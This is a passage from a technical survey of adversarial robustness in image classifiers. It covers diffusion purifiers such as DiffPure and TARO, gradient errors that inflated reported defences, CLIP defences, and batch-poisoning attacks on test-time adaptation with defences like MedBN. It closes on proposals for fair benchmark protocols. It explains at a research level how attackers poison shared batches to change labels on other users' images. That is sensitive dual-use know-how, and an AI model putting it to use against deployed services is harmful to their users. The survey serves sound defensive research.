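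The test used AutoAttack with 20 runs of EoT on 512 images. To save memory, the researchers used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can make the gradient inaccurate.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps for the attacker to differentiate through all of them. With 20 runs of EoT, PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when PGD used adjoint gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test, lowered it only to 63.60%, almost 17 points above the PGD result.

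Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, which guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the input, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel colours without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to 0.00%. Lee and Kim's own diffusion purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, scored 55.82%, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.01% under PGD.

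BPDA works badly on these purifiers because it usually treats a purifier as if it did nothing. That approximation is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found leaves a clean image nearly unchanged. But a diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images.

### How much of the robustness was chance

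DiffPure's original paper showed that the method depends heavily on randomness. When the researchers removed the noise from the denoising steps but kept the same diffusion model, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random draws and concluded that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid effective attacks and have little ability to remove the perturbation.

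Most early tests purified the final altered image once and checked the label. But purification is random, so an attacker who fails can often send the same image again and may get a different result. If the defence labels an image correctly 95% of the time, it has only about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single check therefore understates the risk.

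Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used this stricter test and also found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. Attackers often save memory by recomputing the denoising steps, but rounding errors in some earlier software made the recomputed steps differ from the originals. With these errors fixed, a standard attack did as well, or nearly as well, as attacks other researchers had designed specifically for diffusion purifiers.

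The table shows how DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed. The last two tests used a larger classifier and 256 images.

| Test | Attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's authors, AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | One purified copy gets a wrong label | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | One purified copy gets a wrong label | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | One purified copy gets a wrong label | 46.84% |
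| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Most of ten copies get a wrong label | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Any of ten copies gets a wrong label | 17.19% |

The last figure is harsh as a comparison with static models, because their predictions don't vary between runs. The majority vote is fairer because it gives the defence a nearly stable label for each image, but it also changes the defence, since DiffPure normally purifies each image once. Even with the vote, DiffPure scores far below the 73.71% of RobustBench's leading static model. On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues measured between 29.69% and 32.83% by majority vote, so DiffPure has also lost its early lead over static models there.

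They attribute the failure to the purifier being a neural network itself, which lets an attacker with accurate gradients steer each denoising step so that it produces an image of the wrong class. Its defenders had assumed that it would turn any input into a natural image of the right class.

Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. These cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even when it took a majority vote over 128 copies of each image. The changes stayed within a limit on visible difference but could exceed the L∞ limit, so this result can't be compared with RobustBench's scores. An adversarially trained classifier also failed against these changes, with 0.78% accuracy.

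They conclude that current diffusion purification is not a workable defence, but they still call the approach promising because it keeps clean accuracy high. They suggest purifiers with a private random process that attackers can't see or imitate. Such a defence would fall outside RobustBench's threat model, in which the attacker knows the model completely.

Independent checks are rare because these tests take so much computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that reduced a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD. The attack used only 64 images and took two days on two high-end A100 graphics processors, or about 1.5 processor-hours per image. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 15,000 processor-hours. An earlier attempt in the same project, which trained a network to imitate the purifier, took about 2,000 processor-hours.

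### Gradients that software leaves out

Two recent defences reported more than 90% robust accuracy because the attack software had left out part of the gradient. When a defence changes the image by gradient steps on a loss A, each step contributes a factor I − ηH_k to the attacker's gradient, where H_k contains the second derivatives of A. By default, the machine-learning library PyTorch returns ∇A(x_k) as a constant, which reduces this factor to I. Replacing the factor with I is the usual BPDA approximation, but the researchers applied it by accident and believed they were using the full gradient.

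*CLIPure* (2025) describes a defence for CLIP that purifies the vector CLIP computes for an image, rather than the image itself. The paper reported 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for one version and 88.0% for another. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) restored a missing part of the gradient and reran the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for both versions. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, but this matters less than it would for a claim that a defence works, because an altered image that fools the model is direct evidence of the failure.

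MimicDiffusion failed for a similar reason. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The input affects the result only through gradients of the guidance, so software that treats those gradients as constants gives the attacker no signal. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the full gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% when any misclassified copy among 128 counted as a failure.

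### TARO, the highest recent claim

TARO, from May 2026, reports much higher robust accuracy than any static model on RobustBench. It denoises the image at two or three noise levels and moves the image towards a combination of the results. With two levels, the target is

u = u_c + γ (u_f − u_c),

where u_c comes from the higher noise level and u_f from the lower one. The first removes more of the attack but loses detail, and the second keeps detail but may also keep some of the attack. For L∞ attacks, the best results came with γ = 1.5, which goes beyond u_f in the direction of more detail.

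Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO by placing it in front of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. A variant called TARO-AA adds a second network trained to model adversarial perturbations.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | TARO, two levels | TARO-AA, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with EoT, approximate gradient | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack with EoT, full gradient, 128 images | 71.09% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO scored 17 points lower under the full gradient, slightly below the best static model. TARO-AA's 87.50% is the more important result. It was measured on only 128 images, but the standard error of about 3 points is too small to explain a lead of almost 14 points over the best static model. The evidence is weaker on the attack itself, because a full gradient should do more damage than an approximate one, yet TARO-AA scored slightly higher against it. A difference this small could be due to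 chance. In another test, BPDA lowered the three-level TARO-AA only from 93.59% to 93.04%, which suggests that BPDA had almost no effect on this defence.

Wesego and Rooshenas took more care than most earlier designers, and checked that a shortcut in TARO's gradient calculation was not responsible for its robustness. When they removed the shortcut, the three-level version's score fell from 88.57% to 87.13%. However, all of these figures come from Wesego and Rooshenas, who built the defence. DiffPure's designers also believed that their first test used full gradients, but its score fell by almost 24 points in the next test.

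### Vision-language models

Since 2025, much of the work on adaptive defences has moved to CLIP. An undefended CLIP model has almost no resistance to attack, and adversarial training takes a lot of compute and can reduce the model's accuracy on new kinds of images. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) divides the alternatives into methods that update the model's parameters for each input and methods that change only the image or the vector CLIP computes from it.

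*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presented one of the first of these defences, a test-time counterattack. It builds on the observation that adversarial images have a "false stability", and uses CLIP's own image network to compute a second perturbation that moves the image away from the attacker's chosen position. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes another defence, R-TPT, which instead updates the prompts that stand in for the class descriptions and combines predictions from several random views of the image.

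*FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that adding noise in an amount suited to each image raised CLIP's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's features for an adversarial image change sharply when fine detail is removed from the image. The paper uses this to compute a correction for each image, and reports beating the best earlier method by an average of 18.1% on 16 datasets under APGD.

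When testing defences like these, the target of the attack matters more than which attack is used. Running AutoAttack on CLIP alone produces images that fool the undefended model, and a defence can score well on them by disturbing perturbations that weren't designed to withstand the defence. The same weakness in testing inflated the results for SODEF and AID-purifier.

The defence in *ATAC* (2025) makes altered copies of an image, measures how CLIP's vector shifts for each copy, and corrects the vector if the shifts point in similar directions. The paper includes a better kind of test, using adaptive attacks. One of these makes the shifts agree, which switches the correction on, while searching for a perturbation that survives it. The paper also runs a tailored attack on the counterattack defence and compares the two defences on six datasets. ATAC's own designers ran these tests. The clearest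 test by outsiders is the re-evaluation of CLIPure, in which none of the reported robustness remained.

### Adaptive defences on top of robust models

None of the adaptive defences described here clearly improves on an adversarially trained static model when built on one. Some do improve on an ordinary classifier, but that classifier has 0% robust accuracy under these attacks, so almost anything that keeps hindering the attack counts as an improvement. A purifier that removed part of every attack should also help a model that is already robust.

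The DiffPure paper reported that benefit, using adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with their stronger attack and found the opposite. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two adversarially trained classifiers, alone and behind a diffusion purifier that adds noise over 100 or 200 steps.

| Classifier | No purifier | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
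| Trained with synthetic images (2021) | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The more robust classifier lost more accuracy, and adding more noise increased the loss. This is probably because the purifier discards details the classifier needs and gives the attacker a second network to manipulate, which was not trained on adversarial images. TARO's results don't settle the question, because Wesego and Rooshenas used classifiers trained only on clean images. A fair comparison with a static model would require putting TARO in front of one of RobustBench's leading networks and attacking the two together.

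## Attacks when predictions depend on other test images

An attacker has to alter an image to make a static model mislabel it. If a model adapts to a whole batch, the attacker can alter other images in the batch instead. Someone who uploads pictures to a shared service could then change the label of another user's picture.

Suppose a model re-estimates its batch normalisation statistics from a batch of nine images, whose values in one channel are −1.2, −0.8, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.68, so normalisation turns the 0.8 into 1.17. An attacker who controls the images with values −0.1 and 0.1 alters them so that both values become 4.5. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.99, so the untouched image's 0.8 now becomes (0.8 − 1)/1.99, or −0.10. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which removes the feature from an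 image that the attacker didn't alter. The same attack would have no effect on a static model, because it uses stored statistics.

Methods that take gradient steps, such as Tent, give the attacker a second way to change predictions on other images. The malicious images contribute to the loss, so they influence the new γ and β, and an online method keeps those updates for later batches. Neither attack works on MEMO, because it treats each image separately.

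### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack in 2023. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every image in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. The attacker picks an untouched image x* and a wrong label t, and looks for malicious images M that minimise

CE(f(x*; θ(M ∪ B)), t),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, B is the rest of the batch and θ(M ∪ B) is the model after it has adapted to everything. The search uses PGD, and its gradient runs from x* back to M through the shared μ and σ. In most of the experiments, the attack ignores changes to γ and β, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

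The tests used batches of 200 images at severity 3, with a ResNet-26 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The attacker could change the malicious images without limit, as long as they remained valid images. The table shows how often the untouched image received the attacker's chosen label.

| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Re-estimated statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
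| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.87% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.80% | 83.87% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.80% | 26.40% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.80% | 75.73% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.47% | 98.67% |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch could choose the label of almost any other image in it. Limiting the changes to 8/255 made the attack harder, but it still succeeded close to 100% of the time with 32 malicious images. Wu and colleagues also disguised the attack as weather by adding 20 images with specially designed snow to a batch of snowy pictures. This version worked in 64% to 68% of trials.

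An attacker can use the same method against the whole batch. With 20 malicious images, the error rate on untouched ImageNet-C images rose from 47.79% to 79.03% when the model re-estimated its statistics. An attacker who wants to avoid notice can add a term to the loss to keep the other predictions correct. On CIFAR-10-C, this version still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2%.

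### Protecting the statistics

Wu and colleagues first tried adversarially trained source models. These cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80% when the attacker had 8 images, but attacks with 32 images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing in the training statistics also helped, since the attacker can't change them. With a weight of 0.6 on the training statistics and a robust source model, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time, and accuracy on corrupted images barely fell. The attack distorts the later layers most, so another defence uses only training statistics in those layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more images may still succeed.

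In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean with the median, because a single extreme value can move a mean any distance. They prove that the median stays within the range of the untouched values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. In the nine-image example, the median moves only from 0 to 0.4, and the untouched image's feature stays positive, at 0.19. This is still far below 1.17, because MedBN measures the spread by averaging squared distances from the median, and the two extreme values inflate that average. Using a median for the spread as well gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy substantially.

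SoTTA, published by Gong and colleagues in 2023, addresses the broader problem of streams that contain noisy or irrelevant images. It learns only from images the model classifies confidently, favours parameters that are robust to small changes, and uses a moving average of the batch statistics. Park and colleagues tested it against Wu and colleagues' attack at corruption severity 5, with 40 malicious images out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C and 20 out of 200 on ImageNet-C. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

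| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, with MedBN | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | 83.91% | 19.16% | 97.78% | 0.36% |
| Tent | 72.36% | 18.36% | 91.47% | 0.44% |
| SoTTA | 21.47% | 7.82% | 15.29% | 0.80% |
| Moving average of statistics only | 18.18% | 8.67% | 11.02% | 0.27% |

SoTTA's protection seems to come mostly from its moving average, which did slightly better without the other parts. Filtering by confidence does little, because the malicious images tend to produce confident predictions. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. However, a moving average makes the model adapt more slowly to a real change in the images.

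When there is no attack, MedBN raises error only slightly, from 66.62% to 69.55% on ImageNet-C with re-estimated statistics. But its success against the attack may be partly due to gradient masking. A median depends on one or two middle values, so a small change to a malicious image usually doesn't change it, and the attacker can't tell from the gradient how to move it. Park and colleagues tried an attack designed for MedBN, which also pulled the medians of the malicious and untouched images together. This is not a strong test of the defence, because it succeeded only 7.47% of the time against Tent with MedBN, compared with 18.36% for the ordinary attack.

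### How much an attacker would know

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work exaggerated the danger. They say an attacker on a cloud service would know only the original model, because users can't see each other's images and the model's weights change with every batch. They also object to TePA, the attack in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), which needs no access to other users' images. They say it injects all its poisoned images before normal adaptation starts, which a real attacker could rarely do. The TePA paper also tests poisoned images scattered at random through the stream, and reports that a low proportion of them can do significant damage.

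Su and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks to their stricter rules and designed two stronger ones. Their attacker trains a copy of the adapting model from its predictions on the attacker's queries. The attacker then alters images so that the copy mislabels them, while keeping their internal features similar to those of ordinary images. This similarity makes the harm more likely to spread to other users' images. One attack is designed to cause uncertain wrong predictions, and the other to cause confident ones, which pass entropy filters.

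The table gives error rates on unpoisoned CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, with the poisoned images spread evenly through a continual test. The static model's error was 43.81%.

| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.72% | 26.04% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.46% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 18.12% |

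Under these rules, the earlier attack is weak, but the new ones make Tent much worse than no adaptation. They have little effect on CoTTA. The useful defences Su and colleagues identify include CoTTA's slow-moving teacher, its use of altered copies of the test images, and its random restoration of weights. On ImageNet-C, however, the attacked models still did better than the static model. Tent's error rose from 63.49% to 78.03%, compared with 82.08% for the static model.

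These results only partly address the findings of Wu and colleagues, whose highest success rates were for changing the prediction on one chosen image. Su and colleagues measured the error over all untouched images, which is harder for an attacker to raise. Hiding the current weights also gives limited protection. When Park and colleagues let the attacker see the batch but only the original weights, the targeted attack on Tent still succeeded 53.73% of the time, compared with 72.36% when the attacker could see the current weights. Keeping other users' images secret probably protects more.

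Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, found a way around that barrier. Their attacker knows only the original model, not the other images or the adaptation method. The victim's image is no longer completely untouched, because it must carry a trigger, such as a patch that the attacker has stuck on an object in front of the camera. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly splits a private collection of images into pretend victims with the trigger, images to poison and ordinary images. The attacker then changes the images to poison so that the pretend victims receive the chosen label while predictions for the ordinary images stay the same. Nguyen and Nguyen report about 90% success, with overall predictions close to those of an unattacked model. The attack requires the poisoned images to be in the same batch as the victim's.

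Adversarial images can also do harm by accident. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) mixed them into the image streams for eight online methods that adapt CLIP-style models, and five of the methods lost more than 1% in accuracy. A likely cause is that some of these methods save the adversarial images in memory.

Defences for such streams are at an early stage. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes SAFER, which makes altered copies of each image, discards the version whose features agree least with the rest, and averages the remaining predictions. The adaptation method then learns from this average. The paper reports better accuracy on attacked streams, but the attacker prepared the images in advance on another model and did not target SAFER.

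### DENT and the last move

Adaptation can also serve as a defence against ordinary attacks, in which every image in the batch may be adversarial. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, proposed DENT, short for defensive entropy minimisation. It works like Tent but takes many steps on each batch and resets afterwards. The stronger version, DENT+, gives every image its own γ and β and minimises

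(1/n) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄),

where H is the entropy, p_i holds the predicted probabilities for image i, and p̄ is their average over the n images. The first term makes each prediction more confident. The second spreads the predictions across the classes, so the images still influence one another.

The argument for DENT is that the defender moves last. The attacker uses one model's gradients to choose a perturbation, and DENT then changes the model before it labels the image. Wang, Ju and colleagues applied DENT to networks from RobustBench and tested them with AutoAttack. For a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 74.7% with DENT and 82.3% with DENT+. Wang, Ju and colleagues noted that RobustBench bans optimisation during prediction, which disqualified DENT, and suggested that a new benchmark might be needed.

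In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that almost none of this gain was real. Transduction here means learning from the test images themselves. They tested DENT+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the seven RobustBench networks they used.

| Network | Static, AutoAttack | DENT+, AutoAttack on the adapting model | DENT+, AutoAttack images from the static model | DENT+, strongest attack |
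|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ding and colleagues, 2020 | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% |

AutoAttack reduced accuracy much more when it targeted the static model instead of the adapting one, a sign that the adapting model's gradients were misleading. But, as with SODEF, many of the images that the static model misclassified were probably only just across the boundary between two classes, so DENT could still correct them. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for images that the static model mislabels with high confidence. On these images, minimising the entropy makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. Under the strongest attack, DENT+ gained at most 2.4 points over the static model across the seven networks, and on one network it lost 0.6.

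These tests kept the images in their natural order. Chen and colleagues then let the attacker collect up to 256 altered images and sort them by class before sending them in batches of 128, so each batch contained only about half of the ten classes. All seven networks scored below their static versions, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Carmon and colleagues' network scored 51.8%. The second term of the DENT+ loss probably explains much of these drops, because it pushes predictions towards classes that are missing from the batch.

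### Who moves first

Chen and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows the original model and the adaptation method, and submits a set of altered images. The defender adapts the model to those images, and a referee scores the adapted model on them. The attacker must therefore choose the images before the adapted model exists, while accounting for how they will change it.

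Their attack on this problem, Greedy Model Space Attack, works in rounds:

1. It alters the images to fool the original model.
2. It runs the defence on those images to obtain an adapted model.
3. It alters the images again to fool all the models obtained so far, and repeats step 2.
4. After several rounds, it keeps the set that did the most damage.

A defence can look stronger than it is when the attack targets a different model from the one that labels the image. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), a 2020 defence, retrains the network before labelling each test image, using the most similar images from an adversarially altered training set. Its designers attacked either the original network or the network as updated for the previous image, so their attacks didn't account for the update made for the new image. In Chen and colleagues' tests with an adversarially trained network, RMC scored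 71.7% against a PGD attack on the static network. When the attacker anticipated the next update, RMC scored 39.6%, below the static network's 44.3%.

If the model adapts first and then stays fixed during the attack, the problem is much simpler because AutoAttack can be used directly. But the result applies only to that version of the model, and may not hold if the model later adapts to the attacker's images.

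Moving last may still be an advantage. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) prove that a learner that sees the altered test images before labelling them can have a much better error guarantee than the best one known for a learner that doesn't. The proof covers classifiers of limited complexity, measured by VC dimension, and such guarantees may not carry over to large networks. Chen and colleagues tested URejectron, which has a guarantee of this kind and can refuse to label suspicious images. On traffic signs, it accepted some adversarial images that led to large errors and rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter than usual. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues later combined refusal with learning from the test images and reported strong robustness on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for their defence.

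Chen and colleagues also had one positive result, from adversarially training a new network from scratch each time a set of test images arrived, using random numbers drawn after the attacker had acted. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.29% to 54.12%. Much of this gain may come from secrecy, though, because the attacker had full access to the static network but could only guess at the new one by training ten similar networks. RobustBench's threat model rules out such secrecy, and an ordinary static network with hidden weights would also be harder to attack.

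### What robust accuracy means for a batch

When predictions depend on a whole batch, the usual definition of robust accuracy splits in two. Write f_i(X) for the label that a model gives to image i in a batch X of n images, and δ for the changes to the whole batch. The two versions are

R_joint = min_δ (1/n) Σ_i 1[f_i(X + δ) = y_i]

R_separate = (1/n) Σ_i min_δ 1[f_i(X + δ) = y_i],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. R_joint is the accuracy on the single most damaging version of the batch. R_separate lets the attacker choose a different version of the batch for each image. The two are equal for a static model, because a change to one image affects only that image's label.

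For an adapting model, R_separate can be lower than R_joint. If an attacker can make a model mislabel either of two images but never both at once, R_joint is 50% and R_separate is 0%. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds, which corresponds to R_separate. Chen and colleagues score one final set of altered images, which corresponds to R_joint. Both also depend on how the images are grouped into batches, as the sorted test of DENT+ showed.

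Neither definition covers the attack by Wu and colleagues, because both allow every image to change. Measuring the effect of that attack requires a third quantity, the accuracy on untouched images when the attacker controls m of the n images in a batch. For a static model, this equals its ordinary accuracy on those images for any m. For the ResNet-50 with re-estimated statistics on ImageNet-C, it was 52.21% with no malicious images and 20.97% with 20 in a batch of 200.

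## What a fair comparison would require

An adapted model's score depends on which other images it received, their order, the model's settings and how much time it had. Changing any of these can change which model scores highest, so researchers need to set them all before the test.

### The starting model and the images it may use

The basic comparison is between two runs of the same trained network, one with adaptation and one without. If methods are tested on different networks, a method can look good or bad because of its network's initial accuracy. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) used a vision transformer that scored 29.9% on ImageNet-C at severity 5 without adaptation. The transformer in *RDumb* scored 40.1% on the same corruptions, also without adaptation. A method that added ten points to the first transformer's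 accuracy would only roughly match the second's accuracy without adaptation.

The rules also need to list every image a method may use, including any it processes before the test begins. EATA needs some undamaged images, and Guha Majumdar and Saha gave it 4,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C consists of damaged copies of that test set, so EATA had already processed clean versions of 40% of the pictures. The advantage was probably small, since EATA had no labels for them and barely beat re-estimated statistics, but a leaderboard still couldn't allow it.

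Methods that learn from altered copies of an image can have a similar advantage. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) points out that some of these methods use alterations that also appear in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich already discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and a protocol could also ban them from the altered copies.

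### Image order, batch size and resets

The TTAB benchmark showed that Tent can go from one of the best methods to far worse than no adaptation when images of the same class arrive together. The organisers could publish a file listing the exact order of the images to prevent accidental differences between evaluations. They would need several test streams, because one order can't represent every use. A reasonable minimum would be batches of 1, 16 and 200 images, each with the classes mixed and with the classes grouped.

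The rules must also specify when the model returns to its original weights. Resetting it whenever the corruption changes gives the method information that a deployed system would seldom have. Resets that happen at fixed intervals, or that the method triggers itself, don't require that information.

The effect of omitting resets also depends on the time limit. Alfarra and colleagues ran six methods through all the ImageNet-C corruption types without a reset. With unlimited time, the error of Tent and SHOT (a 2020 method that updates every layer except the last) tended to rise along the stream, probably because they had fitted the early corruptions too closely. With a time limit, both methods made fewer updates and became competitive with EATA and SAR, which filter out unreliable images.

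### Choosing settings without labels

Most adaptation methods have a learning rate and other settings to choose. Researchers often try several values and report the one that gives the highest test accuracy. Users can't do this because they have no labels for their test data.

Cygert and colleagues measured how much this matters for seven methods on five datasets. They tried eight combinations of settings for most methods and sixteen for SAR and EATA, then picked one in several ways:

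- highest accuracy on the test labels
- highest accuracy on ordinary images after adaptation
- highest accuracy on a different corrupted dataset
- lowest entropy of the test predictions
- most consistent predictions for altered copies of the same image
- highest accuracy on 100 labelled test images.

They also tried a measure of how tightly the features of similar images cluster. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100-C for a ResNeXt-29, which scored 53.55% without adaptation. AdaContrast trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of an image.

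| Method | Test labels | Ordinary images | Other dataset | Lowest entropy | Consistency | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 60.16% | 59.93% | 59.56% | 5.32% | 59.56% | 59.17% |
| EATA | 62.44% | 61.78% | 61.86% | 21.01% | 58.60% | 61.95% |
| SAR | 60.01% | 59.47% | 45.65% | 11.68% | 48.75% | 59.26% |
| AdaContrast | 64.43% | 64.43% | 63.70% | 63.69% | 37.97% | 64.43% |
| MEMO | 61.28% | 60.66% | 61.08% | 61.03% | 59.32% | 60.87% |

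Choosing the settings that gave the lowest entropy ruined Tent's results, because this rule favours settings that make the model collapse. MEMO stayed within two points of its best score under every selection rule, probably because it resets after each image, so errors can't build up.

The rule for choosing settings also changed the ranking. Over all five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when the settings were chosen using test labels. Tent beat EATA under four of the five measures that used no test labels.

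Choosing settings with a hundred labelled images brought every method in the table to within a point of its best score, but it breaks the condition that adaptation has no labels. A fairer rule is to choose the settings on separate data and then keep them fixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich's four spare corruption types would suit this, since they come from the same pictures and programs as the test. Settings chosen on them may transfer better than those chosen on a different dataset, which left SAR eight points below the static model. Every method should also get the same number of trials, because a method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky result.

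### Evaluation under time limits

Most tests wait for a method to finish adapting before they supply the next batch. A camera doesn't wait. Alfarra and colleagues therefore simulated a stream that delivers batches at a constant rate, which they set to the speed of the static model. They define a method's relative speed as

C = ⌈r / R⌉,

where r is the rate of the stream, R is the rate at which the method can process images, and the brackets mean rounding up. A method with C = 3 adapts to the first batch and is then busy while the next two arrive. The most recently adapted model labels those two without learning from them, and the method adapts again on the fourth. For methods that don't keep their changes, such as MEMO, the original model labels the skipped images.

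The test used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a reset for each corruption type. Batches had 64 images, except for MEMO, which takes one at a time. The last two columns give error rates, and a dash means the main results don't list a speed.

| Method | Relative speed, C | Unlimited time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Statistics from the test batch only | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
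| Statistics mixed with those from training | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | – | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SHOT | – | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | – | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA | – | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA, a diffusion purifier | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR beat both Tent and SHOT with unlimited time but lost to both under the time limit. CoTTA went from five points better than mixed statistics, which re-estimates statistics without gradients, to slightly worse. DDA lost its entire benefit. At its average speed, it would purify only the first of the about 782 batches in each corruption type.

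The ranking also depended on how fast the images arrived. SAR beat Tent when the stream was at least eight times slower than the static model, but Tent beat SAR when the stream was at most four times slower. EATA was best at every speed because it filters out some images before it computes any gradients.

Time limits can also make adapting worse than not adapting. RoTTA, a method for streams with changing corruptions and uneven classes, learns from a stored selection of past images. On a CIFAR-10-C stream of this kind, its error was 26.5% with unlimited time and 49.0% with the limit, compared with 43.5% for the static model. On ImageNet-3DCC, CoTTA's error rose from 66.4% to 75.6% with the limit, while the static model's was 73.9%.

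These results rest on the generous assumption that a second copy of the model can label the skipped images without using extra time or computing power. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, object that small devices often can't run two models at once. They also object to defining the stream's speed relative to the model's, since a camera's frame rate doesn't fall when someone installs a slower network. The rounding in C is also a problem, because if batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds per batch misses as many as one that takes 200.

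Sreeram and colleagues instead use limits in milliseconds and propose three measures. For a stream with hard deadlines, a missed batch counts as zero:

U = α · a,

where α is the share of batches the method labels and a is its accuracy on them. To beat a static model with accuracy a₀ that never misses a batch, the method needs a > a₀/α.

Tent's accuracy with unlimited time is 42.7% in the table above. If it labels only a third of the batches at that accuracy and has no second model, a rough calculation puts U at about 14%, below the static model's 18.0%. With a free second model, Tent scored 38.4%.

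The second measure is for cases where a person is waiting for an answer. It multiplies each batch's accuracy by a factor that falls as the delay grows. The third is for devices with limited power, such as drones. The method adapts the model until it has used up a fixed budget, and the model then stays frozen. CMF won most often when time was unlimited, but it lost 211 of 240 timed tests that compared nine methods on a ResNet-50.

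No single speed limit suits every use, so a leaderboard should publish accuracy at several limits. It should also record the hardware, the time per image, the peak memory use, and the number of forward and backward passes. RobustBench's record for each model already has a field called "number_forward_passes", but that alone would understate the computation adaptation requires. Tent needs only one forward pass per image, the same as a static model, but its backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, which fits its relative speed of 3.

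### An adapted small model or a larger static one

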